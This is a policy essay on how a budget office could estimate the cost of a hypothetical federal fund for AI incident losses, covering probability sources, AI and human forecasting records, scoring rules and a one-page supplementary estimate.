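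The threshold depends on the same uncertain probability as the score. The audits have to prevent 30 percent of expected losses if the largest incident has a 0.02 percent chance each year, but only 8 percent if the chance is 0.5 percent. A legislator who doubts that audits could prevent even 8 percent has a reason to oppose them at any probability in this range.

If the audits prevented a fifth of each kind of loss, they would also reduce the fund's expected payments by about $36 million a year. The bill's sponsors would like to count this as a saving of $360 million over ten years and spend it. An unproven saving belongs in a note to legislators, not in the official score.

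### Who would supply the probabilities?

CBO relied on insurers' models to estimate terrorism losses. An insurer that sold cover against AI incidents would also have a financial reason to estimate the odds carefully, but its figures would miss some of the losses. CBO reduced its terrorism estimate because some businesses would choose not to buy cover, but an estimate for a fund that paid for all AI losses would have to include uninsured victims too. Insurers also usually cap what they pay, so their prices are little help in estimating a $101 billion loss.

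A standing panel of experts could forecast events that nobody insures. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). A budget office could put its own questions to a panel like this once a year.

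The office would then have to combine the experts' answers. If nine experts put the yearly chance of the $101 billion incident at 0.02 percent and a tenth put it at 0.5 percent, the median is 0.02 percent and the mean is 0.068 percent. The fund's expected payment is $112 million a year using the median and $150 million using the mean. The tenth expert's answer raises the estimate by a third if the office uses the mean, but has no effect if it uses the median. The office could publish both estimates, along with the spread of answers.

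Prediction markets, where people bet on events, seem less suitable. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they cover only a small number of general-interest questions and that people exploit the wording of the rules for settling bets. They are even less suitable for rare events. A contract that paid $1 after a $101 billion incident would be worth a tenth of a cent if the true chance were 0.1 percent, so trading costs could easily exceed the value of the bet.

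AI systems are now also an option. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July FRI found AI forecasters statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best humans. AI forecasters would appeal to a budget office because they are fast. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, which is too slow for most fiscal notes.

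The invented bill needs harder forecasts than these tests require. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, while many clients need a probability for each possible outcome, as the fund does. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it is right about this limitation.

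The analyst also needs to know how much the audits would change the chance of an incident. About a year before Alexander wrote, FRI found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved at this but were still behind the best humans. Even a good conditional forecast may not show the effect of the audits. If the agency mostly orders audits when it expects trouble, years with many audits could also have many incidents, even if each audit is useful.

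FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test how well AI systems answer causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with an AI law. Good results in the game would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the systems can answer causal questions about audits.

### How AI forecasts have fared

The record gives a budget office reason to be careful with any of these sources. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts are among the misses:

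| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
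| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Recent experience did not fix the problem. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are a small set of famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, Todd notes, OpenAI published a solution to one of them.

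Some forecasts about AI have been accurate. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which matters more to a budget office than test scores do. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was close on most tests. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters because cyberattacks are one of the dangers that a fund for AI incidents would have to cover.

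The record suggests that an estimate can go out of date before the bill's first budget year ends. It does not mean that estimates of AI disasters must also be too low, since more capable systems could cause larger accidents or help defenders find weaknesses first.

Todd attributes part of his error to often forecasting halfway between two trends. In early 2025 he didn't know whether AI would keep improving at its faster recent pace or return to its slower earlier one, and progress followed the faster trend. CBO similarly counts half the effect of a regulation that an administration has proposed. If analysts see two plausible paths, they can show the cost under each as well as the cost in the middle.

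### A prize for good forecasts

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would pay people to forecast AI's effects on jobs. The National Science Foundation would run a recurring competition, with $6 million over about five years. Questions could cover AI test scores, the share of companies using generative AI, and changes in employment by occupation. The foundation would score the forecasts at least every six months using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe.

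Another section of the draft comes closer to changing official estimates. The Department of Labor would choose at least 15 occupations and publish employment forecasts for the next two, four and eight years. Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The department would have to publish its methods, compare the forecasts with simpler ones, and score them within 120 days of the official data's release. It would keep everything in a public archive. New forecasts would stop after five years, but the scoring would continue for ten.

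CBO's cost estimates have no comparable system, and a budget office could copy most of this one. But the percentile range would not suit rare disasters. For the invented fund, the range for total payments over ten years would run from zero to $1.6 billion, which would leave out both the $16 billion and the $80 billion payments.

Scoring has trouble with rare events too. A common proper scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives the largest incident a 0.1 percent chance each year, another gives it 0.5 percent, and ten years pass without one, their average scores are:

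0.001² = 0.000001

0.005² = 0.000025

Both look almost perfect, yet the fund's expected payment is $176 million a year under one and $496 million under the other. A competition could instead cover incidents that cost $10 million or $100 million, if these happen often enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The budget office could then give more weight to the best performers. It would have to assume that they are also better at judging disasters, which is plausible but hard to check.

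Published inputs would make political pressure easier to spot. Someone who persuaded the office to use 0.02 percent instead of 0.5 percent for the largest incident would cut the invented bill's estimated cost by almost $4 billion. The office could limit such pressure by fixing its probabilities once a year for all AI bills, before it saw any of their text. Sponsors could still argue that the probabilities were wrong, but they couldn't ask for different ones for their own bills.

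A 2025 bill by Representative Claudia Tenney would go in the opposite direction by letting the chairs of most House committees replace CBO's estimate with one from a large accounting firm, according to Congress.wiki's *Repeal CBO Requirements Act*. The private estimate would count for budget enforcement. Under such a law, a chair could choose a firm partly for its view of the odds. The bill has not moved since Tenney introduced it.

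### Precedents for a second number

Existing proposals on catastrophic risk would mostly change how the executive branch studies it. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) proposed a government-wide search for policies that would reduce such risks and pass a cost-benefit test. OIRA would oversee the review, take public comments and consider research subsidies and new laws as well as regulation. CBO's *S. 4488, Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) covers a bill to create an interagency committee to assess risks to human civilisation. The review or the committee could have produced probabilities for CBO to use, but neither proposal addressed how to score a bill.

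The closest model is a health care bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025), which Obernolte introduced in July 2025. It deals with savings that arrive after the ten-year period of a normal score. Leaders of both parties on the Budget Committee and on the committee responsible for a bill could ask CBO whether preventive care would reduce spending in the two decades after that period. If it would, CBO would have to describe and estimate the savings in a "supplementary estimate" that nobody could use to enforce budget rules.

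The House Budget Committee approved an earlier version by 30 votes to none in February 2024. The House passed it the next month, but it stalled in the Senate, according to The Lobby News' *Dr. Michael C. Burgess Preventive Health Savings Act*.

CBO has to write the supplement only if it finds a saving, so the same rule for AI bills would leave out possible cost increases. The wording would need to require a supplement on risk whether the possible cost went up or down.

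CBO already publishes a second estimate for federal loans and loan guarantees without disrupting the budget process. Its *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects that new loans and guarantees will save the government $15.3 billion by the official method and cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. Student loans are projected to cost $3.6 billion by the official method and $13.7 billion at fair value. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* explains that the budget records only the official figures and that the fair-value figures are for information.

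Supplementary estimates can still cause arguments. Roll Call's *Lawmakers push changes to CBO scoring for preventive health* (2024) quotes a spokesperson for Representative Diana DeGette, a sponsor of the prevention bill, as saying that an extended score "can leave a committee arguing" over which score to use. The spokesperson was describing the existing system, in which committees may request longer estimates but rarely do. A legal ban on using the supplement for enforcement would settle which number counts, but legislators could still quote whichever one they preferred, and the House has twice voted to make fair value the official method for loans.

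### A one-page supplement

For the invented bill, the supplement could look like this, assuming that CBO had decided to score only the staff:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | For information only; not for budget enforcement |
| Official score | $27 million over ten years, for staff |
| What the fund would pay | $1.6 billion after a $3 billion loss, $16 billion after a $21 billion loss, $80 billion after a $101 billion loss; no upper limit |
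| Chance of payment within ten years | 22% for any payment, 5% for one of at least $16 billion, 1% for one of $80 billion |
| Expected payment | Roughly $100 million to $500 million a year |
| The same incidents without the fund | Average losses of about $245 million a year, which fall on victims, insurers or a later Congress |
| Optional audits | If the agency audits 25 developers a year, they pay $50 million; if it audits none, they pay nothing |
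| Break-even test | Audits must prevent about 20% of expected losses (8% to 30%, depending on the odds of the largest incident) |
| Source of the probabilities | Name of the panel, date of its survey, lowest and highest answers |
| Left out | Deaths and injuries; lost tax revenue |
| Next estimate due | January 31, 2028 |

Unlike the uncertainty ratings that some countries use, this page gives the size of the possible loss. It also works for a bill without a fund: the payment lines would be empty, but the page would still show the losses, the audits and the break-even test. Drafters could therefore no longer remove the incidents from the score by deleting the promise to pay for them.

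If the experts disagreed too much for even a rounded expected payment to be useful, the office could leave the expected payment and the chances blank and explain why. The score would still include the payments after each loss and the conditional cost of the audits, since neither depends on the experts.

Staff time limits how many of these pages CBO could write. National Taxpayers Union's *Strengthening the Congressional Budget Office Will Improve Cost Estimates* (2024) puts the agency's budget at $70 million, which has to cover about a thousand estimates a year. CBO warns in *Effects on Direct Spending and Revenues of Legislation Considered Under Suspension* (2026) that it may not have time to estimate the size of even ordinary effects when the House takes up bills under its expedited procedure.

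The extra work need not be expensive if CBO does it only on request. CBO's *H.R. 766, Dr. Michael C. Burgess Preventive Health Savings Act* (2024) estimates that the long-term health projections would cost the agency less than $500,000 in total from 2024 to 2029. AI supplements would probably cost more, because CBO would need a panel as well as analysts. Two analysts at $270,000 each and a panel as expensive as the draft act's forecasting prize would cost about $1.7 million a year, or 2.5 percent of CBO's budget. Most of that cost would be fixed, because CBO could use the same probabilities for every AI bill.

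State offices with ten days to write a fiscal note could not run their own panels, but they could use published probabilities or fill in only the lines that follow from a bill's text.

### A date for the next estimate

CBO does not update an ordinary score after publishing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025), Barr's bill on checking old estimates, would require CBO to review major laws every year for ten years. But it defines a major law as one with projected direct spending or revenue of at least 0.25 percent of GDP, or about $80 billion a year. The invented fund's expected payments are less than 1/400 of that threshold.

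The bill's 10 percent test for errors would also work poorly for the fund. Even if every probability were right, the fund would pay nothing in 97.5 percent of years, which is 100 percent below the estimate. In a year with the smallest incident, it would pay nine times the estimate. An explanation would therefore be required every year, and reviewers would learn almost nothing from it.

For a rare event, it makes more sense to update the inputs. If the panel doubled its estimate of the probability of the $21 billion incident from 0.4 to 0.8 percent, the fund's expected payment would rise from $176 million to $240 million a year. The office would publish both figures and the reason for the change, such as a serious near miss or a new kind of AI system. CBO's work on credit programmes shows that regular updates are practical. CBO and the agencies revised many of their projections for 2026 within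 the same year because of newer data, new methods or different economic conditions.

A year seems a sensible interval between revisions, given how quickly AI forecasts have gone wrong. A fixed date also protects the office from accusations that it timed a revision to help or hurt the law. The office could add an earlier review if the fund made a payment.

A higher estimate would not count against the law's sponsors, because the fund would by then be part of current law. But the new probabilities would affect the scores of later bills if CBO adopted them in its baseline. For example, a proposal to cap the fund's payment at $16 billion per incident would save $64 million a year if the largest incident had a 0.1 percent chance, and $320 million if the panel had since raised that chance to 0.5 percent.
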